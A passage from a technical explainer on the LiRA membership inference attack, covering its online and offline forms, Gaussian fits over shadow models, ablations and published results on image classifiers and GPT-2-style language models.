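| 1 (original only) | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (with mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 (mirror image and some shifts) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 (every version) | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The mirror image alone brings most of the gain, and going from 18 queries to 162 brings none. More queries don't help in themselves. Carlini and colleagues also tested an older attack by Jayaraman and colleagues, which adds random noise to the picture and measures how the loss changes. Even with 100 queries it did no better at low FPR, possibly because training had used flipped and shifted pictures but not noisy ones.

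An attack can catch more members if it keeps the size of each copy's signal as well as its direction. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from LiRA's Gaussian ratio and compares each record's ratio with those of known non-members. Averaging these differences over the copies caught 3.43% of members with no false positives, while only counting how many copies pointed towards membership caught 3.06%. The two methods performed equally at an FPR of 0.01%.

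### What each step adds

Carlini and colleagues started from the LOSS attack and added LiRA's components one at a time. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% after each addition. The offline attack uses only OUT models.

| Component added | CIFAR-10, online | CIFAR-10, offline | CIFAR-100, online | CIFAR-100, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
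| Logit scaling (φ) | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Gaussian likelihood ratio | 5.6% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| Altered copies | 8.4% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

The attack needs a per-record threshold before logit scaling and altered copies can help. When it used both with a single threshold for all records, its TPR was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

Logit scaling alone surprisingly weakens the online attack on three of these four datasets. It barely raises the score on CIFAR-10, and lowers it from 7.4% to 2.8% on CIFAR-100. On two tabular datasets, the score falls from 14.9% to 8.4% for Texas hospital stays and from 2.7% to 0.2% for shopping records. Adding the Gaussian likelihood ratio then raises these three scores to 24.1%, 33.2% and 4.1%, all higher than before scaling.

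Two hypothetical photographs show how this can happen. For a plain truck, φ has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, whether or not the model was trained on it. For an oddly posed dog, φ has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −3 without training on the photograph and 5 with it. Suppose the target model was trained on the dog but not the truck, and φ is 5 for the dog and 14 for the truck. A good attack should rank the dog as more likely to be in the training set.

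On the loss scale, nearly every model has a loss below 0.02 on the truck, so the target's luck barely affects the truck's score. The dog's loss is about 3 without training and almost 0 with it, so the target beats the midpoint by about 1.5 and the dog ranks first. On the φ scale, the target's score is 6 above the midpoint for the truck and only 4 above it for the dog, so a threshold that only shifts the score ranks the truck first. The Gaussian ratio ranks the dog first again, because the truck's two curves coincide, making its Λ 1 at any φ, while the dog's log Λ is 32. Logit scaling magnifies all differences between very confident models, including meaningless ones, which the Gaussian ratio discounts by accounting for the gap between the curves and their spread.

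Scaling alone helps the offline attack, probably because that attack subtracts the OUT mean rather than the midpoint. With the same numbers, the dog scores 8 and the truck 6, so the order is right even without the ratio.

Carlini and colleagues found that applying the Gaussian ratio to unscaled losses also often makes the attack worse. Someone who tested each step separately might have discarded both steps. The gain from each step depends on which ones came before it, so the gains in the table don't measure each step's independent contribution.

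### How Gaussian φ really is

Brännvall tested the Gaussian assumption record by record, with 254 shadow models for each of 12 combinations of dataset and model. For 1,000 records at a time, an Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, compared each record's roughly 127 IN values of φ with the best-fitting Gaussian, and did the same for the OUT values. At the 5% level, the test rejects about 5% of truly Gaussian samples, so a rejection rate near 5% indicates a good fit.

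| Dataset and model | IN samples rejected | OUT samples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.4% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 74.3% | 11.1% |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet | 57.3% | 67.2% |
| Location records, 3-layer network | 85.0% | 12.9% |

ResNet and WideResNet are closely related image classifier designs, but on CIFAR-100 the Gaussian fit is near-perfect for one and fails for three-quarters of IN samples for the other. A tester therefore can't infer the fit from the dataset, or assume that φ is Gaussian because it was in the original paper.

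LiRA can work well even when the fit is bad. It reached its highest TPRs, 45% and 68% at an FPR of 1%, on the two combinations with the worst IN fit, at 85% and 74%. When the IN and OUT values lie far apart, almost any reasonable curve will separate them. Brännvall also tried estimates that are less sensitive to outliers, such as trimmed means and medians, but they didn't improve the attacks.

Brännvall attributes LiRA's robustness to the target's φ usually falling in the bulk of the distribution, where the Gaussian is accurate, so that errors in the tails don't change the ranking of most records. That is reasonable for most records, but the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% depends on the few non-members with the largest Λ. A large Λ means that the target's φ is plausible for an IN model and very implausible for an OUT model, so the IN density comes from the bulk of its curve and the OUT density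 from the far tail. Most false positives are non-members whose φ landed in the upper tail of their OUT curve.

Suppose that a record's OUT values follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. A tester who fits a Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation, and sets the cut-off so that 0.1% of non-members should exceed it, will find that 0.5% do. For a target of 0.001%, the actual rate is about 0.14%, more than 100 times too high. Normality tests are little help in detecting this, because a sample of 127 values contains, on average, only about 0.13 values from the top 0.1%.

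Niu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on low FPR. They used the Shapiro–Wilk normality test, with 127 models per side, to sort CIFAR-10 records into thirds by how Gaussian they were. Their attack's AUC fell only from 73.0% on the most Gaussian third to 71.7% on the least, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 9.6% to 7.5%, a drop of more than a fifth. So the misfit seems to hurt the attack more at low FPR, though the attack still works. The thirds may differ in other ways that affect how easily a model leaks them, and CIFAR-10 is a mild test because φ fits better there than on most of Brännvall's other datasets. Brännvall's comparisons are mostly at an FPR of 1%, with the caveat that 32 target models give limited precision at 0.1%.

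How much a bad tail matters also depends on who runs the attack. An auditor counts false positives among real non-members, so a badly fitted curve worsens the ranking and lowers the TPR but doesn't falsify the reported FPR. An outsider has to choose the cut-off without that check. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested the outsider's case in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* by setting LiRA's thresholds from shadow models alone. The FPRs on the target differed from the intended ones, and at extremely low FPRs the set of records LiRA flagged changed a great deal between training runs. Bad tails and ordinary randomness in training may both contribute to this.

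## The online attack, with IN and OUT models

Carlini and colleagues call the full form of LiRA, which uses both IN and OUT models, the online attack because the tester can't train the IN models until they know which record to test.

### The procedure

The tester starts with the target model, a record with its true label, and a source of similar data. Carlini and colleagues give the attack as 15 lines of pseudocode, which amount to eight steps:

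1. Start two empty lists, one for IN values and one for OUT values.
2. Draw a training set at random from the data source.
3. Add the record to that set, train a model on it, and write the model's φ for the record in the IN list.
4. Take the record out of the set, train another model, and write its φ for the record in the OUT list.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 N times.
6. Calculate the mean and variance of each list. These are μ_in, σ_in², μ_out and σ_out².
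7. Query the target model on the record and calculate its φ.
8. Divide the height of the IN Gaussian at that φ by the height of the OUT Gaussian. The result is Λ.

Steps 3 and 4 take nearly all the computation, and neither uses the target model. The tester queries the target model only in step 7, either once or, if they also use altered copies of the example, a few times.

The tester needs many rounds because the two models in a round differ in their random starting weights as well as in the record, so either can be more confident by luck. In an example from slides for a talk by Carlini and colleagues, five models trained on an image have losses on it between 1.1 and 4.3, and six models trained without it have losses between 7.5 and 12.1. A target with a loss of 2 would clearly belong with the first group. The two groups are rarely this far apart for real records, so LiRA needs the Gaussians.

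The same steps work with any number that a tester can compute from a model. Carlini and colleagues tried replacing the confidence with the size of the loss gradient, which measures how much one more training step on the record would change the model's weights. Computing it requires access to the weights. The AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.724, but the TPR at low FPR didn't improve.

### Two records with the same confidence

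Suppose the target model gives the correct label of two different records a probability of 0.995. For both records φ = log(0.995/0.005) = 5.29, and the loss is 0.005, so the LOSS attack has to treat them identically. The shadow models behave very differently on the two records, though:

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| IN models' φ: mean and standard deviation | 6 and 2 | 6.5 and 1.5 |
| OUT models' φ: mean and standard deviation | 1 and 1.5 | 6 and 1.5 |
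| Height of the IN curve at 5.29 | 0.187 | 0.192 |
| Height of the OUT curve at 5.29 | 0.0044 | 0.238 |
| Λ | 42 | 0.81 |

The height of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ at φ is exp(−(φ − μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)). On record A's IN curve, the target's φ lies 0.35 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 0.1995 × 0.939 = 0.187. On A's OUT curve, it lies 2.86 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.266 × 0.0166 = 0.0044.

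Logarithms are easier to work with in practice, and Jälkö and colleagues use them to define the LiRA score. With a single query, the earlier formula for log Λ gives 4.10 − 0.06 − 0.29 = 3.75 for record A and 0.11 − 0.32 + 0 = −0.21 for record B.

A model that never saw record A typically gives A's label a probability of about 73%, so the target model's 99.5% suggests that it trained on A. A model that never saw record B typically gives B's label 99.75%, slightly more than the target's 99.5%, which is weak evidence that the target did not train on B. If members and non-members are equally common, the probability of membership is 98% for A and 45% for B.

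Record B could well be in the training set, but the attack gives almost no evidence either way, and no realistic confidence would have changed that. Λ reaches 10 for B only when φ is about 16.6, which means a confidence of 0.99999994.

The procedure outputs Λ, and the tester must then choose a threshold for calling the record a member. Carlini and colleagues introduce the attack as choosing the likelier explanation, which means a threshold of 1. This maximizes correct guesses when membership is decided by a fair coin flip, but it would wrongly label A a member for about 6% of models trained without it, and B for about 43% of models trained without it. Even A's Λ of 42 is too low if the tester wants an FPR of 0.1% for that record. That requires a φ of at least 5.64, where Λ is about 87, and the target's φ is 5.29.

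When the two curves have different widths, Λ doesn't always rise with confidence. Take a record whose IN values have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and whose OUT values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Λ is above 1 only while φ is between 4.3 and 10.3. Above 10.3 the wide OUT curve is higher again, so the attack counts the target's very high confidence as evidence that it did not train on the record. This is harmless if the standard deviations are right, since an IN model would almost never reach 10.3. It matters more if the tester has few IN models and has underestimated the spread of their values.

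### What N counts

The loop in the pseudocode runs N times and trains two models each time, for a total of 2N. In the text of the same paper, N is the total number of models, half trained on the record and half not. A programmer who set N to 256 and followed the pseudocode would train 512 models, twice as many as Carlini and colleagues used for most of their results.

Later work generally follows the text. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) describes its online LiRA as having 256 shadow models, 128 of each kind. Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer also train 256, with every record a member in exactly 128. The attack fits each Gaussian to values from only half the models, so 64 shadow models give 32 values per Gaussian.

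### One set of models for every record

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in total to attack all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training pictures. They trained each model on a random half of one fixed pool of records, drawn so that every record was in half of the training sets. Each model therefore serves as an IN model for the records it trained on and as an OUT model for the others. Following the eight steps separately for each picture, with 256 models per picture, would require training 12.8 million models.

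The result is a large table with a row for each model and a column for each record. Here is a corner of one, with invented values of φ:

| Shadow model | Truck | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 (IN) | −2.4 (OUT) | 5.0 (IN) |
| 2 | 7.7 (OUT) | 4.6 (IN) | 4.1 (IN) |
| 3 | 6.9 (IN) | 5.3 (IN) | 1.2 (OUT) |
| 4 | 8.4 (OUT) | −3.5 (OUT) | 2.0 (OUT) |

To test the dog, the tester fits one Gaussian to the IN values in its column and another to the OUT values, then compares the target model's φ for the dog with both. The tester can test the ship from its own column of the same table, without training any more models.

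The idea comes from Feldman and Zhang, who trained models on random subsets to measure memorisation. The number of models this takes depends on the precision wanted, however many records there are. They also prove a bound on the error. If t models each train on a share p of the pool, the expected squared error of a memorisation score is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t)

plus a term that is negligible for large t. The two fractions are there because about pt models trained on the record and (1 − p)t did not, and the score is a difference between the two groups' averages. The sum is smallest when p is one half, where it equals 4/t. Feldman and Zhang nevertheless used 70%, which gives 4.8/t, because a larger subset comes closer to training on the whole dataset.

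There are two ways to draw the halves. If a coin flip decides whether each record goes into each training set, the number of IN models varies by record, usually between 112 and 144 out of 256. Alternatively, the tester can pick exactly 128 of the 256 models to train on each record, as Carlini and colleagues did. The training sets then vary in size, typically by a hundred or so pictures either side of 25,000, which hardly matters.

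The drawback is that every shadow model trains on only half the data. This matches the target in most published evaluations, where it also trained on a random half, but a developer who wants to test a finished model will have trained it on all the data. Carlini and colleagues faced this mismatch when they attacked CIFAR-10 models that the developer Huy Phan had trained on all 50,000 training pictures. They added the 10,000 test pictures to the pool and trained each shadow model on 50,000 of the 60,000, which gave each picture an average of 213 IN models but only 43 OUT models. The attack still worked, with a TPR of about 5% at an FPR of 0.1% on one of these models, a ResNet-34.

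Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, avoid the problem another way. They pick 500 pictures to audit, put each one into a random half of the training sets, and include the other 49,500 pictures in all of them. Every model therefore trains on nearly the full dataset, but they can test only those 500 pictures.

An outsider benefits less from the shared table because the online attack needs IN models for each record it tests. Testing a record that wasn't in the pool when the tester trained the shadow models requires training more of them.

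### Using one of the models as the target

To evaluate the attack, an auditor needs a target whose training records are known. Any shadow model from the random-halves design can serve, because each was trained on a known half of the pool. The auditor sets one aside, attacks it using the rest as shadow models, and checks the verdicts against the list of records it was trained on. If model 1 in the table above were the target, the auditor would compare its φ of −2.4 for the dog with the values from models 2 and 3 (IN) and model 4 (OUT).

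According to Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues used one model from each run as the target. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues instead used each of the 256 models as the target in turn, with the other 255 as shadow models, partly because a single target can be unusually easy or hard to attack. Aerni and colleagues did the same with 64 models, which gave them 500 membership verdicts per model, or 32,000 in total.

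Using each model in turn as the target makes very low FPRs measurable. With 256 CIFAR-10 targets, the attack makes 6.4 million predictions on non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to 64 false positives, compared with 0.25 for a single target. These predictions aren't independent, however, because the same 256 models serve as the targets and are used to estimate the IN and OUT distributions.

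When every record is in exactly half of the training sets, setting a model aside as the target also reveals which records it trained on. If the target trained on a record, 127 IN models and 128 OUT models remain for that record; otherwise the numbers are reversed. LiRA fits its curves without using these counts, so its scores remain valid. An attack that fed the counts to a trained classifier could score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

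### The 2022 results

Carlini and colleagues ran the online attack on three image datasets and one collection of text. Their results date from 2022:

| Dataset | Target model | Trained on | Shadow models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 25,000 pictures | 256 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 25,000 pictures | 256 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | about 500,000 pictures | 64 | 0.765 |
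| WikiText-103 | Small GPT-2 | about 500,000 sentences | 256 | 0.715 |

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and WikiText is a dataset of Wikipedia articles. Carlini and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each dataset except ImageNet. Each CIFAR model took only about six minutes to train.

All three image classifiers labelled their training images perfectly. Their test accuracy was about 90% on CIFAR-10, 65% on ImageNet and 60% on CIFAR-100, and the attack's AUC was higher where the gap between training and test accuracy was larger. At low FPR, however, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models. Carlini and colleagues present this as a sign that good generalisation doesn't guarantee privacy, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the ImageNet attack used a quarter as many shadow models.

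A set of CIFAR-10 models of various sizes and training recipes provides better evidence for the same point. Models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy were generally easier to attack, but some pairs with the same gap differed a hundredfold in TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. More accurate models also tended to leak more.

Carlini and colleagues then re-ran eight earlier attacks under the same conditions, giving 256 shadow models to those that use them. The table compares LiRA with the best of the eight on each dataset. The researchers didn't include ImageNet in this comparison.

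| Dataset | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Best earlier attack | LiRA, TPR at 0.001% FPR | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | Long and colleagues, 2.2% | 2.2% | Sablayrolles and colleagues, Watson and colleagues, 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | Sablayrolles and colleagues, 7.4% | 11.2% | Watson and colleagues, 0.9% |
| WikiText-103 | 1.4% | Watson and colleagues, 1.1% | 0.09% | Watson and colleagues, 0.02% |

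On CIFAR-10, the 8.4% true-positive rate means that LiRA identifies about 2,100 of the 25,000 members while wrongly labeling 25 non-members as members. With the same number of false positives, the attack by Long and colleagues identifies about 550 members.

The paper reports that LiRA is ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low FPR. That is about right for the two CIFAR datasets at an FPR of 0.001%, where the improvement is roughly twentyfold and twelvefold. At 0.1% it is closer to fourfold. On WikiText the advantage is much smaller, and the method of Sablayrolles and colleagues has a marginally higher balanced accuracy, 65.7% against 65.6%. LiRA's CIFAR figures also include the gain from altered copies, which most of the earlier attacks don't use, but LiRA is still well ahead at an FPR of 0.1% without them.

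The attack by Ye and colleagues has no entry at these FPRs because it can't target an FPR below 1/N. It came second on balanced accuracy for CIFAR-10, with 60.3% to LiRA's 63.8%. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* later compared both attacks with the LOSS attack and one newer method on CIFAR-10, and LiRA again did best.

The 2022 target models were fairly vulnerable to membership inference by today's standards. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues got much lower true-positive rates when they trained target models with stronger protection against overfitting.

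These scores are also averages over whole datasets, so they can greatly understate the risk to some records. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 in the same random-halves set-up, with 64 shadow models, and found a TPR of about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. They then used 20,000 models to measure the TPR for each picture separately, and for the most exposed picture it was 99.9%. Many of the most exposed pictures were mislabelled or strange, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

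### Language models since 2022

For several years nobody knew whether the modest WikiText result would carry over to larger language models, because the attack requires training so many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out. The models had the GPT-2 design and between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and the training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. As with CIFAR-10, the researchers gave each model a random half of a fixed pool, so a training set of 10 million texts needed a pool of 20 million. After initial tests they settled on 128 shadow models.

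They departed from the 2022 recipe only in fitting the Gaussians to each text's average loss, because this gave an AUC of 0.678, compared with 0.576 for the model's raw scores. Logit scaling is therefore not a safe default for text, even though it matters so much for image classifiers.

Each model was trained on a single pass through an amount of text suited to its size. LiRA beat guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Bigger models weren't consistently easier or harder to attack. The AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million weights, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at about a billion. Hayes and colleagues had expected the AUC to stay roughly the same across sizes and could only suggest explanations, such as small differences between training runs.

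The attack did better when the model was trained for more passes over its text. Against a model with 44 million weights trained for one pass, the attack had an AUC of 0.620. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design for two passes on half as much text, the AUC was 0.744. This may help explain why the 2022 attack did as well as it did on WikiText, where the target was trained for 20 passes. Developers of large language models often make only one pass.

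## The offline attack, with OUT models only

The online results all come from testers who knew which records they would test before they trained any shadow models. An outsider often doesn't know this in advance, so their existing shadow models give only OUT values for a new photo. Training 128 IN models for that photo takes almost 13 hours on one machine, at about six minutes per CIFAR-10 model. Photos that arrive together can share these models, but each later batch needs new ones.

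Carlini and colleagues therefore also describe an offline attack, in which the tester trains all the shadow models in advance, without using any of the records to be tested. To test a record, the tester only queries these models and the target model.

The two forms thus differ in when the tester learns which record to test. An auditor who owns the data pool knows every record from the start. Training each shadow model on a random half of the pool gives this auditor the IN values without any extra models, and ignoring those values would only weaken the measurement. The offline attack still helps an auditor estimate what an outsider could achieve with one fixed set of models.

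That outsider doesn't need data that overlap with the target's training set. The CINIC-10 experiment with separate training images was an offline attack with 128 OUT models. Its AUC was 0.682, compared with 0.692 when the training sets could overlap.

### The one-sided test

The offline attack skips the IN half of the online procedure: the tester trains no IN models and estimates no IN mean or variance. That leaves μ_out, σ_out and the target's φ. One curve can't give a ratio, so the tester instead calculates how much of the OUT curve lies below the target's value:

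Λ = Pr[Z ≤ φ], where Z follows the OUT Gaussian, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out

Carlini and colleagues reuse the letter Λ for the offline score, which is a probability between 0 and 1, while a likelihood ratio can be any positive number. To calculate the score, the tester subtracts μ_out from φ, divides by σ_out, and looks up the share of the standard normal distribution below the result.

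Records A and B from the online example both had a φ of 5.29 on the target model. Record A's OUT values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its φ is 2.86 standard deviations above the mean and Λ is 0.998. Record B's OUT values have a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation, so its φ is 0.47 standard deviations below the mean and Λ is 0.32.

Subtracting Λ from 1 gives a p-value, the probability that a model trained without the record would be at least this confident about it. It is 0.2% for record A and 68% for record B. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues state the offline test in this form: the tester calls the record a member when the p-value is below the FPR they want. If the OUT Gaussian is accurate, that fixes the FPR for each record separately, whether the record is easy or hard. For an FPR of 0.1%, φ must be at least 3.09 standard deviations above the OUT mean, and for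 0.001% at least 4.26. Record A passes at 1% and fails at 0.1%. A raw likelihood ratio has no such scale, and the tester has to work out separately which FPR a ratio of 42 corresponds to. (The p-value of 0.2% is not the probability that A is a non-member, which also depends on the IN curve and on how common members are.)

In practice it is better to store the number of standard deviations, because in 64-bit arithmetic Λ rounds to exactly 1 once φ is about 8.3 standard deviations above the OUT mean. The most exposed records would then all tie. Brännvall writes the score as log Φ((φ − μ_out)/σ_out), where Φ is the share of the standard normal distribution below a value. The logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged, and a careful implementation can calculate it without the rounding problem.

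Without the division by σ_out, this would be the shift-only attack of Watson and colleagues, applied on the φ scale. The division made no difference on CIFAR-10, but on the Texas hospital records it raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 19.0% to 24.6%.

### What the missing IN curve costs

For a single record, the offline attack often does as well as the online attack, even without the IN curve. If the two curves are equally wide and the IN curve has the higher mean, the likelihood ratio always rises with φ. A threshold on either the ratio or the offline score is then equivalent to a threshold on φ, so the two attacks flag exactly the same models at the same FPR. Record A's curves have slightly different widths, but φ still has to reach 5.64 for an FPR of 0.1% under either attack.

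The IN curve matters when a tester compares records. Take a third record, C, that training barely affects:

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUT mean and standard deviation | 1 and 1.5 | 6 and 1.5 | 2 and 1 |
| IN mean and standard deviation | 6 and 2 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 2.2 and 1 |
| Target's φ | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5 |
| Offline score | 0.998 | 0.32 | 0.9987 |
| Online likelihood ratio | 42 | 0.81 | 1.8 |

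The offline attack ranks C as the likeliest member because the target's φ is three standard deviations above C's OUT mean, which is very unusual for a model trained without C. But that φ is almost as unusual for a model trained with C, because the IN curve is only 0.2 higher. The online ratio is therefore only 1.8, which is weak evidence of membership, and the target probably just happens to be confident about C.

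At an FPR of 0.2%, the offline test classifies C as a member and A as a non-member. It would detect 63% of the models that trained on A, but only 0.4% of those that trained on C. The tester can't tell from the OUT curves alone which records the test can detect.

Having many records like C in the pool lowers the overall TPR. Suppose training has no effect on 90% of records and raises φ by four standard deviations on the other 10%. At an FPR of 0.1%, most of the offline attack's false positives come from the first group, where it does no better than chance. It catches 82% of the members in the second group, for an overall TPR of 8.3%. The online attack never flags the first group, so it can allow an FPR of 1% in the second group and still average 0.1%. It catches 95% of the members there, for an overall TPR of 9.5%.

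Because the offline score treats records evenly, someone who wants to know the FPR for one particular person may prefer it to the online ratio. It is the rescaled score that Jälkö and colleagues recommend for pooled results, without the sign flip, which requires the IN mean.

Without IN models, the tester also can't tell when very high confidence is evidence against membership. In the earlier example, with an IN mean of 6 and standard deviation of 1, and an OUT mean of 2 and standard deviation of 2, a φ of 12 gives an offline score of almost exactly 1 but an online ratio of about 0.008.

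### How much weaker it was in 2022

Carlini and colleagues found that, on their four main datasets, the offline attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than the online attack's with the same number of shadow models. The online attack uses half of those models as IN models and half as OUT models, while the offline attack uses all of them as OUT models. The online attack therefore has the advantage of IN models, and the offline attack has twice as many OUT models. The table below adds two simpler datasets, of Texas hospital stays and shopping records.

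| Dataset | TPR at 0.1% FPR, online | TPR at 0.1% FPR, offline | AUC, online | AUC, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 7.1% | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 22.3% | 0.925 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | not given | not given | 0.765 | 0.728 |
| WikiText-103 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.715 | 0.713 |
| Texas hospital stays | 33.2% | 24.6% | not given | not given |
| Shopping records | 4.1% | 1.4% | not given | not given |

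The online AUCs come from 256 shadow models and the offline AUCs from 128 OUT models (64 and 32 for ImageNet). Part of the gap in AUC could therefore come from the offline attack using fewer models.

The loss on the shopping records is about two-thirds, well above 20%. Carlini and colleagues consider both datasets too simple to support general conclusions, but the result shows that the method's loss isn't always as small as it is on CIFAR-10.

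### A wider gap in 2026

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues re-ran the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026, using a baseline meant to reproduce the 2022 set-up, including the 18 queries per picture. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 10.3% online and 3.3% offline, which is also a loss of about two-thirds. The online attack did better than in 2022 and the offline attack did worse, so a difference in how much the models leaked overall can't fully explain the changes.

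Luck in the choice of target model can't explain the 7.1% either. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues attacked 256 models in turn, the offline TPR had a standard deviation of only 0.34 percentage points, so 7.1% is far outside the normal range.

The estimated spreads cause a small part of the problem. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues used one shared variance for all pictures, the offline TPR rose to 4.5%, although the same change made the online attack slightly worse. Perhaps some pictures have very narrow OUT curves, so a small difference between models amounts to many standard deviations.

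When training stopped might also matter. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on validation data, and those versions may come from different stages of training. If the target were slightly more confident than the other models on every picture, pictures with narrow OUT curves would get high offline scores whether or not they were members. The online attack is partly protected, because a picture whose IN and OUT curves coincide gets a ratio near 1 however confident the target is.

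The scoring code is another possible explanation. The one-sided formula is for a single φ, and a Gaussian over 18 copies of a picture has no single upper tail. A programmer could average the 18 values of φ before the test or the 18 log-probabilities after it, and these choices rank pictures differently. Settling the question would require running both sets of code on the same models.

Brännvall's experiments suggest that a two-thirds loss is unusual. With 64 shadow models and an FPR of 1%, the offline TPR was 3% to 33% lower than the online TPR across all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The smallest and largest drops were both on CIFAR-10, from 3.9% to 3.8% for a ResNet and from 12.9% to 8.7% for a WideResNet.

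Adding shadow models doesn't close the gap between the offline and online attacks. Averaged over the 12 combinations, LiRA's offline TPR at an FPR of 1% was 3.4 percentage points below its online TPR with 8 shadow models, 5.0 points below with 64 and 5.1 points below with 254. Extra OUT models make the estimate of the OUT curve more precise, but they provide no information about how a model behaves after training on the record.

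### Assuming an IN curve

A tester without IN models for a new record still has them for the records in the shadow models' training sets. Later offline attacks use those records to estimate the new record's missing IN curve.

The simplest guess is that training raises φ by the same amount Δ for every record and leaves the spread alone. The tester estimates Δ as a typical gap between IN and OUT values on the records they do have. Putting μ_out + Δ in place of μ_in in the equal-width Gaussian ratio gives

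log Λ = (Δ / σ²) × (φ − μ_out − Δ/2)

Brännvall describes LiRA's own offline attack this way, although the 2022 paper gives only the one-sided test. If σ is also the same for every record, both scores rank records by φ − μ_out, so the distinction doesn't matter. With a separate σ for each record, the rankings can differ.

Assuming the same shift Δ for every record makes it possible to compute a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't replace the information that the IN models would have provided. With Δ = 2 and each record's own OUT spread, the assumed ratio is about 19 for record A and 55 for record C, so C still ranks first. The error comes from assuming that training on C raises φ by 2, when it raises it by only 0.2.

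BASE, an attack that Lassila and colleagues published in 2025, makes an assumption that varies with the record's difficulty. As Brännvall explains, its score is

log p − α log p̄

where p is the target's confidence, p̄ is the average confidence of the shadow models on the same record, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In the online form α is 1 and the average covers IN and OUT models together. Offline, every model is an OUT model, so p̄ is too low, and a smaller α compensates. If p̄ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the attack in effect compares the target with a confidence of 0.32. If p̄ is 0.99, the comparison value barely moves, to 0.995. Hard records thus get a larger correction than easy ones, which is sensible because models have more to gain from training on them. A hard record that training doesn't help, like the hard inliers and hard outliers in the CIFAR-10 plots, would still get the wrong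 correction.

Brännvall's attack, BaVarIA, takes the whole IN curve from a prior fitted to other records. RMIA, another recent attack, uses the same formula in its online and offline versions.

*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* replaces the assumed curve with a small neural network. The network takes the target's raw loss and the difference between that loss and the OUT average, and learns from the shadow models' own records which combinations indicate membership. The raw loss helps because most members end training with a low loss. If the target gives a record's label a probability of 27% and OUT models give it 0.2%, the one-sided test will treat the record as a likely member, but a model trained on the record would usually give its label a higher probability than 27%.

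Brännvall tested how much the raw loss adds to different offline scores, again with 64 shadow models and averaging over the 12 combinations. Adding the loss to the simple BASE score raised its TPR at an FPR of 1% from 12.8% to 20.7%. Adding it to LiRA's offline score raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.807 but lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 9.3% to 7.5%. LiRA's one-sided test was therefore better without the loss for an auditor who cares about confident identifications.

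## How many shadow models the estimates need

Every LiRA score rests on means and standard deviations that the tester estimates from shadow models, and these estimates improve slowly as the tester trains more models. In the online attack, N shadow models give n = N/2 values of φ for each of a record's two curves. If the values follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the typical errors are:

- error in the mean: σ/√n
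- relative error in the standard deviation: 1/√(2(n − 1))

A statistics note, *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?*, explains the second formula. It subtracts 1 from n because the mean is estimated from the same values. For large n, halving either error takes about four times as many models.

### What a bad spread does to the tail

A tester who wants an FPR of 0.1% from the offline test puts the threshold 3.09 estimated standard deviations above the OUT mean. If the estimated standard deviation is 13% too small, the threshold is only 2.70 true standard deviations above the mean, and 0.35% of non-members pass it. If the estimate is 41% too small, the threshold is 1.83 true standard deviations above the mean, and 3.4% pass.

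| Values in the curve, n | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the standard deviation | FPR if the standard deviation is too small by that much | Average FPR over many repeats of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50σ | 41% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 0.25σ | 18% | 0.58% | 0.45% |
| 32 | 0.18σ | 13% | 0.35% | 0.24% |
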